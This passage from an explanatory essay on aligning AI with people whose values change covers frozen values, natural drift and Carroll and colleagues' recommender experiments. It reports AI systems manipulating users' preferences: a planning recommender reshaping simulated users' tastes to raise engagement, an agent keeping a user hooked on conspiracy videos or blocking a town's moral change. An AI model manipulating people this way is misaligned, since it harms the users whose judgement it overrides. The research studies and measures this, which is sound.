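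Christiano didn't think the strong form of this could work. As people grow wiser, they may realise that something in their past went wrong. If they say so, the agent will choose a different past and they won't exist, so they have a reason to claim they are satisfied. If people favour their own future in this way, the agent also loses its reason to gather resources for them. Christiano saw no way to restore that reason without giving up the separation between the judges and the world they judge, which protects people from manipulation. He thought many other approaches had the same problem in a worse form, and that some seemed to avoid it only because they were vague about what "values" means.

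### Values frozen at the start

Designers who don't trust any future deliberators could fall back on the values people hold when the agent starts. That gives up later moral progress, and the agent may even gain by preventing it. In Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences. The AI's best policy is to keep showing him the videos, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Relearning his preferences every so often may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. Or suppose the town's founders believed that only landowners should vote. An agent that serves the founders' values has a reason to stop their grandchildren from changing the rule, which is the same kind of interference as in the sushi example.

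Holding an agent to a person's original values may not preserve those values in the person. An agent that serves the would-be poet's original ambition turns him into someone who rates each step of that life at −10.

Some common training methods favour a particular moment in a person's life. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the work of Carroll and colleagues, notes that learning from demonstrations favours the preferences people had when they gave the demonstrations, while training on people's ratings of an AI's output favours their judgement after seeing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a personalised assistant treats its current estimate of the user's preferences as a fixed target. The user and their society may then change through cultural drift, a new generation or a sudden shift in conditions.

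### Natural drift

A less rigid standard lets people's values change, but only as they would have changed without the system's influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this with recommenders, software that chooses what to show people online. Ideally, they would have measured how preferences develop in someone who can see everything available and fully controls their own development. Nobody has data on such people, so they instead used a recommender that shows items at random and called the resulting changes natural.

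They tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle and started near 130 degrees. Users gradually adapted their preferences to what they expected to see. In two regions of the circle their choices were more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers compared recommenders that maximised immediate engagement with recommenders that planned ahead. They also trained a version of each with a penalty for moving users away from two safe reference points, their initial preferences and their naturally drifting ones. In the table, each column scores the same clicks by a different set of preferences:

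| Recommender | Users' actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement. It did this by changing users' tastes so that they enjoyed things they would have scored below zero under both their initial tastes and tastes that had drifted naturally. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

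The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum in the last column, so some of their large improvement there is to be expected. It matters more that the method still worked when the researchers no longer gave it the users' true psychology. Using a model learned from records of what simulated users saw and clicked, they trained a penalised recommender that scored 15.52 and an unpenalised one that scored 3.36. When they used the same model to grade the two recommenders, it ranked them correctly but gave the unpenalised, manipulative one 7.17, more than twice its true score.

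Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they warn that real people's preferences depend on their beliefs about the world, while the simulated users had no such beliefs. They also warn against using initial preferences as the only reference point, because a system might then try to stop people from changing at all.

Using a random recommender as the baseline removes the recommender's influence, but the feed still draws on whatever others have published. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. If the developer's AI has written half of the posts about the town's land, it will have written about half of the posts on that subject in a random feed. Natural drift can therefore include the same hostile persuaders as the default world.

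Two years later, Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for people whose values change, including frozen values and natural drift. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was too cautious to be practical. They also found that telling a different story about the same mathematical example could make the AI's influence seem welcome. The mathematics alone may therefore not determine whether an influence is manipulation or education. *Constructive Alignment* likewise concludes that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count, and it regards influence on those preferences as natural and not bad in itself.

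One of the eight standards avoids choosing among a person's possible selves. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. The agent must then pick an allowed policy that cannot be swapped for another allowed one that is better for some of those selves and worse for none. In the town, draining the land that floods would probably pass, since it helps whether the residents come to want parks or housing. Building houses would fail if residents who want parks would rather leave the land empty, and building parks could fail if residents who want housing would rather leave it empty. The standard still uses an inactive agent, but only to set a minimum for the active one to match, and nobody has to deliberate in the world where the agent does nothing.
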